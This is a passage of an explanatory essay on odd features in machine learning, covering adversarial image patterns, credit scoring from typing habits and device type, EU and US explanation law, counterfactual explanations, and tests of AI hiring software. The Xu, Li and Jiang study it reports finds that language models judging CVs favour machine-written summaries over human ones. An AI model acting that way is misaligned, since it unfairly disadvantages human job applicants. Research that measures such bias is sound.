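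Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether the same feature appears under very different methods, and testing whether people can use it to intervene in the world. The last test suits science better than photo classification. If a network uses a pattern that nobody understands to predict how a protein folds, and chemists can use that pattern to produce a particular fold, the pattern is probably not an artefact.

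Results on the second test are mixed. Standard alterations made for one network often fool networks of other designs, which suggests that the networks learn similar features. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that a feature is truly useful only if it helps across training paradigms, and argues that non-robust features are not real in this sense. The two findings are compatible, because the photographs could contain patterns that only certain kinds of training pick up. Engstrom and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, which stores more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap.

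Agreement between networks trained on the same dataset also cannot show whether they learned a property of cats or of how someone collected the cat pictures. Data from changed conditions are more informative. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Training on the altered images gave 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's warning about visible traces applies here because the targets were random.

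Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small alterations to images, which rely mainly on robust features. On unaltered retinal test images, the ordinary network scored 82.9% and the resistant network 72.6%. When the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the ordinary network fell to 27.7% and the resistant network to 60.9%. The resistant networks did better under such changes on four of the five datasets, all except pneumonia. This suggests that many non-robust features behave like shortcuts, whatever their origin. But the images were only 32 pixels wide and the changes were artificial, so a test with scans from another hospital is still needed.

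### Human sensitivity and newer models

People may be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altering a briefly shown picture changed what people reported seeing, for example from a cat to a dog. In a 2019 study, Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images and asked which label a computer would give them. The participants did better than chance on most images, although guessing a computer's answer is not the same as seeing the object. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) cites another study in which, according to its title, subtle alterations influence human as well as machine perception.

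The effect on people may depend on which network the alterations target. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined a model that combines several resolutions of the same image. Alterations of at most 8 out of 255 brightness steps that fooled this model also changed what people saw in a fair number of cases. For example, most people mistook an altered image of a house for a road, as the model did. These are selected examples, but they contradict the usual assumption that changes of this size never affect what people see. People can also overlook larger changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looking for alterations flagged 42% of altered images when changes were limited to 16 steps and 27.4% when they were limited to 8.

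Recent work still finds clear differences between people and vision models. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences on altered images, whether or not the human viewers had a time limit. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings of images altered in less restricted ways and found that a strong colour change that was obvious to people caused a network trained to resist small alterations to fail. Such training also does not guarantee human-like categories, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

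Ordinary and resistant networks also differ on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with 17 resistant ones, including vision transformers, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one comparison, the ordinary network was right and the resistant one wrong on 10% of the photographs, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues believe that non-robust patterns misled the ordinary network on that 4.3%. When they removed fine detail from those images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

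Almost any change would probably have produced some recovery, because the researchers had selected images that the network got wrong, so its accuracy on them could only rise. In a better-controlled test, they transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image into another image, and the wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of the original image. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group, but a similar number of others took their place.

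## Loans: device type, typing habits and the right to an explanation

The odd features in credit scoring are often easy to name, unlike the fine image patterns that classifiers pick up. At a German online furniture shop, customers who typed their name or address in lower-case letters left bills unpaid more than twice as often as customers who used capitals. Researchers have no agreed explanation for this pattern.

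### A furniture shop's unpaid bills

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 purchases from the shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop ships the furniture first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order is in effect a short-term loan, of about €320 on average. If a customer hasn't paid after three reminders, the shop passes the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers count this as a default.

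For 254,808 of the purchases, the shop had a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment histories. Of these purchases, 0.94% ended in default. The researchers compared the bureau's score with what they call the digital footprint, ten features that the shop's website records when someone visits or registers.

| Feature | Default rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the email address at the first attempt | 5.09% | 0.88% without an error |
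| Name or address in lower case | 2.14% | 0.84% with capitals |
| Order from a mobile phone | 2.14% | 0.74% from a desktop computer |
| Order between midnight and 6 am | 1.97% | 0.85% between 6 pm and midnight |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% | 0.51% with T-Online |
| Android device | 1.79% | 1.07% with Apple's iOS |
| Number in the email address | 1.41% | 0.84% without a number |
| Own name missing from the email address | 1.24% | 0.82% with the name |

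The after-midnight penalty in the invented loan example therefore has a real counterpart. Differences in default rates grow when features are combined. Customers with a Mac and a T-Online email address defaulted on 0.36% of purchases, compared with 4.30% for those with an Android device and a Yahoo address. The riskiest tenth of customers by credit bureau score defaulted on 2.69%.

Even the most striking feature is weak evidence about any one person. About 95% of the customers who mistyped their email address paid their bills, so a shop that refused all of them would turn away roughly 19 customers who would pay for each one who wouldn't. This shop instead combined the footprint with the bureau score and refused payment by invoice only to people with a predicted default risk above 10%. That cut-off makes financial sense if an unpaid order costs the shop nine times as much as a paid order earns.

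### Accuracy with and without the credit bureau

A logistic regression using only the bureau score had an AUC of 0.683. A model using only the footprint reached 0.696, and a model using both reached 0.736. The two sources combine well because they overlap little, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between the bureau score and a score built from the footprint.

The researchers calculated these figures on the same purchases they had used to fit the models, which tends to overstate a model's performance. So they also fitted each model on a random half of the purchases and tested it on the other half, 100 times. The AUCs fell by less than 0.01. The 2018 paper describes the footprint as equalling or exceeding the bureau score, while the journal version, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), claims only that it matches the score, which better fits the small difference between the two.

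Both random halves of the data contain only customers whom the shop had accepted, and it had already used the footprint to decide whom to accept. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”*, asks whether the predictions would be different for the people it turned away. They might be, because a customer who typed in lower case and was still accepted probably had something else in their favour, such as a good bureau score. The study may therefore understate how risky lower-case typists are in general.

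Wang also doubts that the result applies to long-term loans such as mortgages, because the average purchase is so small that few customers can have defaulted for lack of money. Berg and colleagues partly answer this with data on customers who came back to the shop. When the footprint predicted a default risk one percentage point higher than the bureau score did, the bureau score later fell by about 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or by 0.28 points after allowing for its starting level. The footprint therefore contained information that the bureau obtained only later. This supports using the footprint for other kinds of credit, but it is indirect evidence about mortgages.

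The shop's own results also improved. For purchases above €1,100, it already used bureau scores and added the footprint on 19 October 2015. According to Wang's summary, the share of customers allowed to pay by invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%, while the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. No comparison group stayed on the old system, so other changes that autumn may have contributed. For smaller purchases, the default rate more than halved, but the shop introduced a second bureau score at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects.

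### Income, character and typing errors

Some of the features are probably proxies for income. Berg and colleagues cite American research in which owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. T-Online addresses came with a relatively expensive internet package, while Yahoo and Hotmail were free. The shop had no income data, so the researchers could not test this explanation directly.

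Other variables may be proxies for character. Customers who arrived through a paid advertisement defaulted on 1.11% of purchases, compared with 0.64% for those who arrived through sites such as price comparison pages. The researchers connect this difference with studies of impulse buying. They also suggest that the hour of an order reflects self-control, but a nurse who orders at night may be working a night shift, and the data contain no information about working hours. Their explanation for names in email addresses is weaker still, because it rests on an analogy with companies, which tend to do better if they carry their owner's name.

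Fraud explains some of the link between numbers in email addresses and default. Between 10 and 15% of the defaults were fraud, and fraudsters often create many email accounts by adding consecutive numbers to the same word. Customers who put their year of birth in their address therefore look a little more like fraudsters.

Before any adjustment, the odds of default were about six times as high for customers who had made a typing error in their email address. Reminders sent to the wrong address don't explain this, because customers had to correct the error before they could order. Phone keyboards don't explain it either, because the odds were still 5.25 times as high with device, time of day and the other footprint features held constant. Haste, carelessness, fraud, poor eyesight, dyslexia and writing in a second language are all possible causes. Someone deciding whether the feature is fair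 would treat these causes very differently, but the default rate is the same whichever is correct.

The researchers say they did not try to find a single cause for each feature, but the accuracy figures suggest that income is not the main cause. The features that cost money to change, such as the device and the email provider, reach an AUC of 0.61 on their own, compared with 0.67 for the remaining features. Controlling for age, region and month changed little, except that the advantage of a T-Online address shrank somewhat because T-Online users were older.

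### Email addresses and exclamation marks in insurance

Insurers have used similar details. In 2018 British newspapers reported that Admiral, a car insurer, quoted higher prices to people with Hotmail addresses. Admiral replied that some email domains are associated with more accidents than others. That may be true, but without figures nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference is or whether it remains after allowing for age and driving record.

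Two years earlier, Admiral had planned to offer young drivers a discount based on their Facebook posts. It would have treated short, concrete sentences, lists and plans to meet at a set time as signs of a careful person, and exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" as signs of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the scheme just before its launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to make decisions about eligibility. Admiral defended the scheme as voluntary and said it could only lower prices. That makes it less harsh than a surcharge, but a driver who often uses exclamation marks would still pay more than an otherwise identical driver who doesn't.

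*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) reports that insurers in the Netherlands charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. The letter may be a proxy for something relevant to an insurer, such as a subdivided house in a crowded street, but the tenant of 4A in a quiet village would pay the same surcharge.

### Groups that people cannot recognise or leave

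Discrimination law protects people against unfavourable treatment because of characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. People who type in lower case have no such protection unless somebody can show that this habit stands in for membership of a protected group. Wachter, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, looked for a way to extend the law to such groups, including ones that people understand, such as dog owners, and ones that have no everyday name, such as those defined by mouse movements.

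Wachter argues that marking down a group such as dog owners does the same harm that anti-discrimination law was written to prevent. People lose access to credit, work or housing because of something they can't influence, and they can't plan their lives around the rules. She argues this even though the usual reasons for protecting a group don't apply, since dog owners have no history of oppression and a bank that marks them down need not consider them inferior.

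Wachter argues that an automated system can make other characteristics as fixed in practice as a person's place of birth, which she calls artificial immutability. She gives five causes, and the furniture shop illustrates several of them. A customer who doesn't know that capitals count has no reason to use them (opacity). Telling her only that "online behaviour" counts would not help much (vagueness), and any advice could be out of date once the model is retrained (instability). Some systems measure things people do involuntarily and without noticing, such as eye movements. Others use patterns that have no meaning in ordinary life, such as combinations of pixels, so people would not know what to change even if they were told.

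Disclosure would deal with the first two causes but not the last two. Once the shop explains its rule about capitals, any customer can follow it, but an applicant who learns that a camera is tracking her eyes still can't control how her pupils react. Artificial immutability is therefore a stronger objection to using features like eye movement than to using features like lower-case typing.

Wachter also proposes that decision criteria should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and empirically coherent, meaning that they have a proven or at least an intuitive connection with the decision. The fourth requirement is hard to apply to the shop. The connection between typing errors and unpaid bills is proven in the sense that it appears in a quarter of a million purchases and holds up on data not used to build the model. But Wachter objects to companies that settle for a correlation without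 looking for a cause. The typing features therefore meet her requirement only if a reliable correlation is enough. If she requires a known cause, many respectable features would fail too.

### Who gets credit because of odd features

The best argument for using the digital footprint is that it also works for people without a credit history. For 15,591 of the purchases in the shop's data, the credit bureau had too little information to score the customer. Berg and colleagues found that the footprint predicted default about as well for these customers as for everyone else, with an AUC of 0.683 compared with 0.688 on data held back from training. These customers defaulted more often, on 2.49% of purchases, so a shop with no other information might well refuse them all.

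Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020) make a similar case for data from mobile phones and social networks. They used machine learning to predict what would have happened if a lender had accepted applicants it refused, and concluded that the lender could lend to more people with fewer defaults. Since those loans were never made, their defaults are estimates that depend on refused applicants behaving like accepted ones with similar data.

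At the furniture shop, the footprint changed who received credit but left the number of people about the same, so its effect on access was more modest than these arguments suggest. Before October 2015, the shop accepted about 10% of customers without a bureau score, choosing them by the area they lived in. After it switched to the footprint, it still accepted about 10%, but their default rate fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. The shop said it could not have sustained the earlier losses, so without the footprint it might have stopped accepting these customers altogether.

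Wachter writes that decision criteria should rest only on characteristics within a person's control, but the criteria that would replace an odd feature are seldom ones that people control. By that standard alone, typing habits do rather better than the conventional data. A customer can start using capitals today, but she can't easily move to a better neighbourhood, and a newcomer to Germany can't produce a ten-year payment history. Berg and colleagues point out that the German bureau's score may itself draw on age, gender and previous addresses.

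Still, wider access for some doesn't answer the complaint of a customer who is refused because of her typing when her bureau score alone would have got her accepted. A lender could avoid such refusals by using the footprint only to accept people whom the bureau score would exclude, and never to refuse people whom it would accept. The lender would then prevent fewer defaults, since some of the reduction comes from refusing customers with good bureau scores and bad footprints.

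Berg and colleagues worry about a different harm. If people know that lenders watch such details, they may start to manage their everyday behaviour with a future loan in mind and become afraid to express their personality online. Control over a criterion is only worth having if meeting it is a reasonable thing to ask of people. It is reasonable to ask them to pay bills on time, but not to buy a more expensive phone to look creditworthy.

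### The €10 phone contract

European law gives people some right to know how such decisions are made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK had a good credit score, which made the refusal more puzzling.

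The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, or even adequate reasons for withholding it. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, a second Austrian court was unsure exactly what the company had to provide and referred the question to the Court of Justice.

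According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. It must describe what it actually did, so a general leaflet about credit scoring is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

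Merely handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Suppose the furniture shop sent a refused customer this formula:

log odds of default = −4.2 + 0.9a + 0.8b + 0.5c

She could not learn anything from the formula without knowing what a, b and c stand for, what values the shop entered for her and where its cut-off lies. Even then, she might struggle to understand it, because most people don't think in log odds. For a neural network with millions of weights, the full formula would be longer than a book, and she would learn even less from it. A useful answer might be that the shop considered an unpaid invoice from last year, her use of lower-case letters and the hour of her order, that the invoice mattered most, and that her estimated risk was 11.9%, above the 10% limit.

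Companies often reply that such details are trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, identifies the Austrian provision at issue as Section 4(6) of the country's Data Protection Act. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, for example by comparing the customer with named others.

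A customer may thus never see the most sensitive details, but the company can no longer decide alone what is secret. This matters more for odd features than for ordinary ones, because lenders have more reason to keep the odd ones secret and customers are more likely to object to them. A lender gives little away by admitting that it looks at unpaid bills, but if it admits that it looks at capital letters, fraudsters will start using them.

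### SCHUFA and the AI Act

CK's claim depended on an earlier judgment about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes or ends a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Credit decisions usually involve both a bureau and a lender. Before then, the bureau could say that it only calculated a score and decided nothing, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment later addressed how much the bureau has to explain, which the SCHUFA judgment had left open.

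Both judgments interpret rules about decisions without meaningful human involvement. If a bank employee really weighs the score against other information, the bank can argue that these rules don't apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice, as long as the company bases the decision on a high-risk AI system's output and it significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems used for pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't include car insurance, so Article 86 would not help the driver with the Hotmail address.

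Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anybody can rely on it before that date. Until then, the GDPR and the two judgments are the safer basis for a claim.

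### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender may not say only that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

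The American duty is narrower than the European one. The lender must name the factors that counted most against the applicant, but need not explain how or why they did. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. An American furniture shop that refused credit mainly because of lower-case typing would have to say so, but would not have to justify using that factor.

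The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied this to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest item on a standard form is not enough if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular in 2026 should check that it is still in force. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and doesn't depend on the circulars.

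A lender can easily find the principal reasons for a refusal if the score is additive, because it can rank the factors by how much each contributed. For a neural network, the lender has to estimate the contributions with a separate method such as LIME, and two methods can produce different rankings for the same refusal.

### A true explanation that justifies nothing

The Court's suggestion about changes in a customer's data describes a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a company might tell a customer, "If you had had no unpaid invoices last year, we would have accepted your order." Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in 2017. One attraction is that a company can provide it without revealing the rest of the model.

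To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the smallest change that is enough:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to the model accepting x′

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version and d measures how far apart they are. Someone has to choose d, which means deciding, for example, whether switching to capital letters is a smaller change than ordering six hours earlier. There is no correct answer, and different choices lead to different explanations of the same refusal.

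The invented furniture-shop formula illustrates the uses and limits of such explanations. The variable a is 1 if the customer left an invoice unpaid last year, b is 1 if she typed in lower case, and c is 1 if she ordered after midnight; each is otherwise 0. If all three are 1, her log odds of default are −2.0, which is a risk of 11.9%. The shop refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses her.

| Change | Log odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
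|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 11.9% | Refused |
| Order before midnight | −2.5 | 7.6% | Accepted |
| Use capital letters | −2.8 | 5.7% | Accepted |
| No unpaid invoice | −2.9 | 5.2% | Accepted |

The shop can therefore tell her, "If you had typed your name and address with capital letters, you could have paid by invoice." Anyone can confirm this by running the model again with that one change. She can also act on it by using capitals next time. A statement such as "if you were ten years older" could be true of some other model, but she couldn't act on it.

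Yet the explanation is no evidence that the shop was right to refuse her. It describes how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether lower-case typists pay less reliably, whether the habit is a proxy for dyslexia, or whether the shop's savings justify turning her away. A model that assigned random penalties to the third letter of customers' surnames would produce equally accurate counterfactuals.

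Following the advice would lower her predicted risk from 11.9% to 5.7% without making her any more likely to pay. In the real shop's data, about 8% of purchases came from customers who typed in lower case, and 2.14% of those purchases ended in default, compared with 0.84% of the rest. If every customer used capitals, the shop would see a single group with a default rate of 0.94% and could no longer tell the two groups apart. Advice to pay her invoices on time would take a year to show results, but following it would change the behaviour that the shop is trying to predict.

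The shop can also choose which explanation to give. Each of the three changes in the table would have been enough, and a company that wants to avoid embarrassment will mention only the unpaid invoice. The customer would find that reasonable and never learn about the capitals. A single counterfactual like this would probably not satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires the company to explain which data it used and how. An American lender that listed the two largest contributions would have to mention both the invoice and the typing.

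An embarrassing counterfactual is more useful to a customer who wants to object, because it shows her which feature to object to. She then needs a rule that obliges the company to defend that feature. Wachter proposes a right to reasonable inferences, which would require a company to justify its use of data before making important decisions with them. The company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. For lower-case typing, the shop's default rates could largely meet the last requirement. To meet the first, the shop would have to find out why these customers pay less often, which it has had no commercial reason to do.

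## Job applications: bookshelves, wording and repeated scoring

Some of the software that employers use to screen job applicants can give the same application different scores on different runs, unlike a credit score built from a fixed formula. If two versions of an application receive different scores, the detail that differs between them may therefore not be the cause. A test has to score each version repeatedly and compare the scores within each version as well as between the two.

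### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested video software from Retorio, a start-up in Munich. The software analyses a candidate's voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions to produce a profile of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a brochure on the broadcaster's methods, the team made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. Video producers also altered recordings of a diverse group of other people. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports the main results:

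| Change | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|
| Glasses on the actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf on the actress | Much less neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art behind an Asian candidate, instead of a plain background | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |
| Darker recording of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Altered sound | Little effect |

The altered recordings are stronger evidence than the actress's performances because adding a bookshelf to a recording leaves every word and gesture unchanged. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so some of the apparent effect of the glasses or headscarf may come from small differences in how she spoke or moved. Inverse reports the direction of the changes but no scores, so it is hard to say how often they would alter a hiring decision.

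Retorio replied that these factors also count in a normal job interview. That defends the bookshelf by appealing to human-likeness, one of Bell and Wang's four tests, and interviewers probably do notice backgrounds. But it doesn't make the bookshelf relevant, and a shelf that a video editor added is no evidence of anyone's conscientiousness. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the usual reason for buying such software, which is to make hiring depend less on an interviewer's personal taste. In a press article quoted on downes.ca, Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said he did not know the details of the journalists' methods, and that the company intends its software to be "an assisting tool" rather than the deciding factor.

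The test shows that the software responded to the background, but not why. If the training data consisted of people's ratings of videos, the software may have learned the raters' prejudice in favour of people with books. If the data came from personality questionnaires, conscientious people may have had more bookshelves behind them, which would make the shelf a proxy for conscientiousness. Or the training videos may have included so few plain backgrounds that the pattern arose by chance. Only someone with access to the training data could tell which explanation is correct.

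### The same CV, different scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, describes the campaign group's tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, earlier that year. Two staff members each wrote a plain CV, one for a legal officer job and one for a technologist job. The group created ten identical listings for each job and submitted the same CV once to each.

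On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Scores also varied when the group submitted the same CV ten times to a single listing. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist a 28% match in eight of ten cases.

An employer who interviewed everyone with a score above 6 would sometimes invite the legal officer applicant and sometimes reject them on the same CV. When Privacy International set up new listings with a cut-off at 6, the sorting was erratic too. Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. It also left three legal officer applications unsorted, including one with a score of 7 that should have gone to interview. Privacy International suspects a technical fault.

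The scores probably vary for a more ordinary reason, which is random sampling. At the time, Talenteria used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the program running it usually draws each piece at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 40%, the same CV will receive a 7 about six times in ten. A developer can set the program to always pick the most probable piece, which removes most of the variation. The CV would then receive a 7 every time, but the model's probabilities would be unchanged, and the recruiter would no longer see any sign that the score was uncertain.

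In its reply, *Annex A* (2026), Talenteria accepts that AI scores can vary somewhat and says that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The point is fair, but neither side measured how much recruiters vary on these CVs, so the tests can't show whether the software is less consistent than the people it assists. Privacy International answers that human recruiters can at least explain their reasoning.

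Talenteria also says the results may not describe its current product. It has moved to GPT-5-generation models, draws more specific scoring criteria from each job description and now lets recruiters override a score. It releases a new version about once a month. Privacy International objects that two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may therefore receive scores from different models, and an update can change individual results even if average accuracy stays the same.

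Some of the group's other findings are harder to interpret. Staff gave identical scripted answers in 16 automated video interviews, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. But the interviews were not identical, because the program generated different follow-up questions each time and sometimes asked the same question twice. On Manatal, adding a requirement for proficiency in one of the six official languages of the United Nations raised a candidate's match from 60% to 70%, although the CV named no language skills. The software may have inferred English from the language of the CV, but it gave no explanation for the increase.

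Privacy International's test of "knockout questions", which can disqualify a candidate immediately, produced a result that is easier to explain. The employer's expected answer listed Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. A candidate who answered Rust, "JS", C++, Python and SQL received one star out of four and the verdict "No match", because Java and C# were missing and some of the languages the candidate named were not on the list. Talenteria says that knockout questions are for strict requirements like a work permit or a licence, but Privacy International found no such guidance on the page where it set up the questions.

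### Why a single comparison would mislead

If the software always gives the same input the same score, a single paired-input test that changes one detail of an application is enough to show that the detail affects that application's score. Bayerischer Rundfunk provides an example from a different investigation, which tested systems that rate how sexually suggestive an image is. Two of the four systems gave a bare-chested male reporter a low rating, but a very high one when he put on a black bra, although he was showing less skin.

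If scores vary from run to run, a single pair shows very little. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether it helps to describe a gap in a CV as "medical leave" (version A) instead of "voluntary leave" (version B). The software scores each version five times, out of 100:

| Version | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71, 78, 74, 69, 73 | 73 | 3.4 |
| B | 70, 76, 72, 75, 67 | 72 | 3.7 |

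The means differ by 1 point, while each version's score typically varies by about 3.5 points between runs. An auditor who ran each version only once could have obtained any of 25 pairs of scores, with version A ahead in 14 and version B in 11. An auditor who got 78 and 67 would report that "medical leave" raises the score by 11 points, while one who got 69 and 76 would report that it lowers it by 7.

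The standard error shows how precisely five runs of each version measure the difference:

standard error = √(3.4²/5 + 3.7²/5) ≈ 2.2

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +6 points. The test provides no good evidence that the wording matters, but it doesn't show that the wording is harmless either, because the data are compatible with an effect of 5 points. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error would shrink to about one point either way.

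The variation between runs may matter more to the applicant than the wording. If the cut-off is 72, each version passes three times out of five.

Running the same CV more often also has limits, because the effect of a phrase may differ from one CV to another. If an auditor tests m CVs and runs each version of each CV n times, the standard error of the average effect is

√(τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn))

Here σ is the variation between runs and τ is the variation in the effect between CVs. If σ is 3.5 and τ is 2, running both versions of one CV 100 times gives a standard error of about 2.1 for applicants in general. Running both versions of 100 CVs once each also takes 200 runs, but gives a standard error of about 0.5. An auditor who wants to know how the software treats a phrase should therefore spread the runs over many CVs, with enough repeats to measure σ, while an applicant checking her own case needs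 repeated runs of her own CV.

An auditor who tests many details also has to expect false alarms. If 20 details have no effect and each is tested at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A striking result needs a second test on new CVs before anyone relies on it.

### Machine-written applications

Privacy International also asked ChatGPT to write a CV for each of its two candidates, and these scored higher than the candidates' own. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV scored 4.57 every time except once, when it scored 4.4. Even the 4.4 is 1.1 points above the best score for the technologist's own CV, so variation between runs can't explain the gap. The largest lead Privacy International reports, 3.67 points, exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the best score for a ChatGPT CV with the worst score for a human-written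 one.

The machine-written CVs did better despite obvious faults. They left out the names of employers and universities, and the technologist's CV had a placeholder in square brackets instead of a degree.

However, the CVs differed in more than who wrote them, so this was not a clean paired-input test. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) shows that the prompt to ChatGPT included the entire job listing, while the candidates' own CVs were bare lists of education and work experience. Talenteria replied that a CV closely tailored to a job description may seem to fit better because it contains more matching terms, and Privacy International also suspects keyword matching. To separate the effect of authorship from that of tailoring, a tester would need four CVs for each candidate, two written by a person and two by ChatGPT, with one of each pair tailored to the listing.

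Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, isolated the effect of who wrote the text more carefully. They took 2,245 CVs written by job seekers in 24 occupations before language models were in wide use. For each CV, several language models wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the CV. A model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the stronger one. Because models can favour longer texts or whichever comes first, the researchers limited the length of the new summaries and randomised the order of each pair.

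The basic measure of bias is a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(model picks its own text) − P(model picks the other text)

A model with no preference scores 0%, and one that always picks its own text scores 100%. A positive score could just mean that the model writes better summaries, so the researchers adjusted for features such as tone, vocabulary and sentence structure, and asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. After adjustment, the bias against human-written summaries was 67 to 82% for the major models. A bias of 82% means that, between two summaries of equal measured quality, the model would pick its own 91% of the time.

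The study's title attributes this to self-preference, but the comparisons between models only partly support that explanation. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and, much more strongly, to those of LLaMA 3.3-70B. GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent preference for their own text over other models' text. Their results fit a general preference for machine-written prose at least as well as a preference for their own.

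In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The advantage in real hiring could be smaller. The models had to choose between two summaries, with no job description or other information, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every pair. A recruiter's software usually weighs a whole CV, and a slightly better summary might hardly change the score. The models also date from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

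Two simple remedies reduced the bias by 17 to 63%. One was to instruct the model to ignore who or what had written the text, and the other was to combine its vote with those of smaller models that had a weaker preference. Even after a 63% reduction, a model with a bias of 82% would still choose its own text in about 65% of pairs.

### Chad Markey's leaves of absence

Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, applied in the 2025–26 cycle to 82 residency programmes, where new American doctors train. He had good grades, at least ten published papers and warm recommendations, and was shocked by the number of rejections. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an autoimmune disease that left him unable to walk for six months. His record described the leaves as "voluntary", as if he had taken them for personal reasons, although a letter in his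 applications explained the illness.

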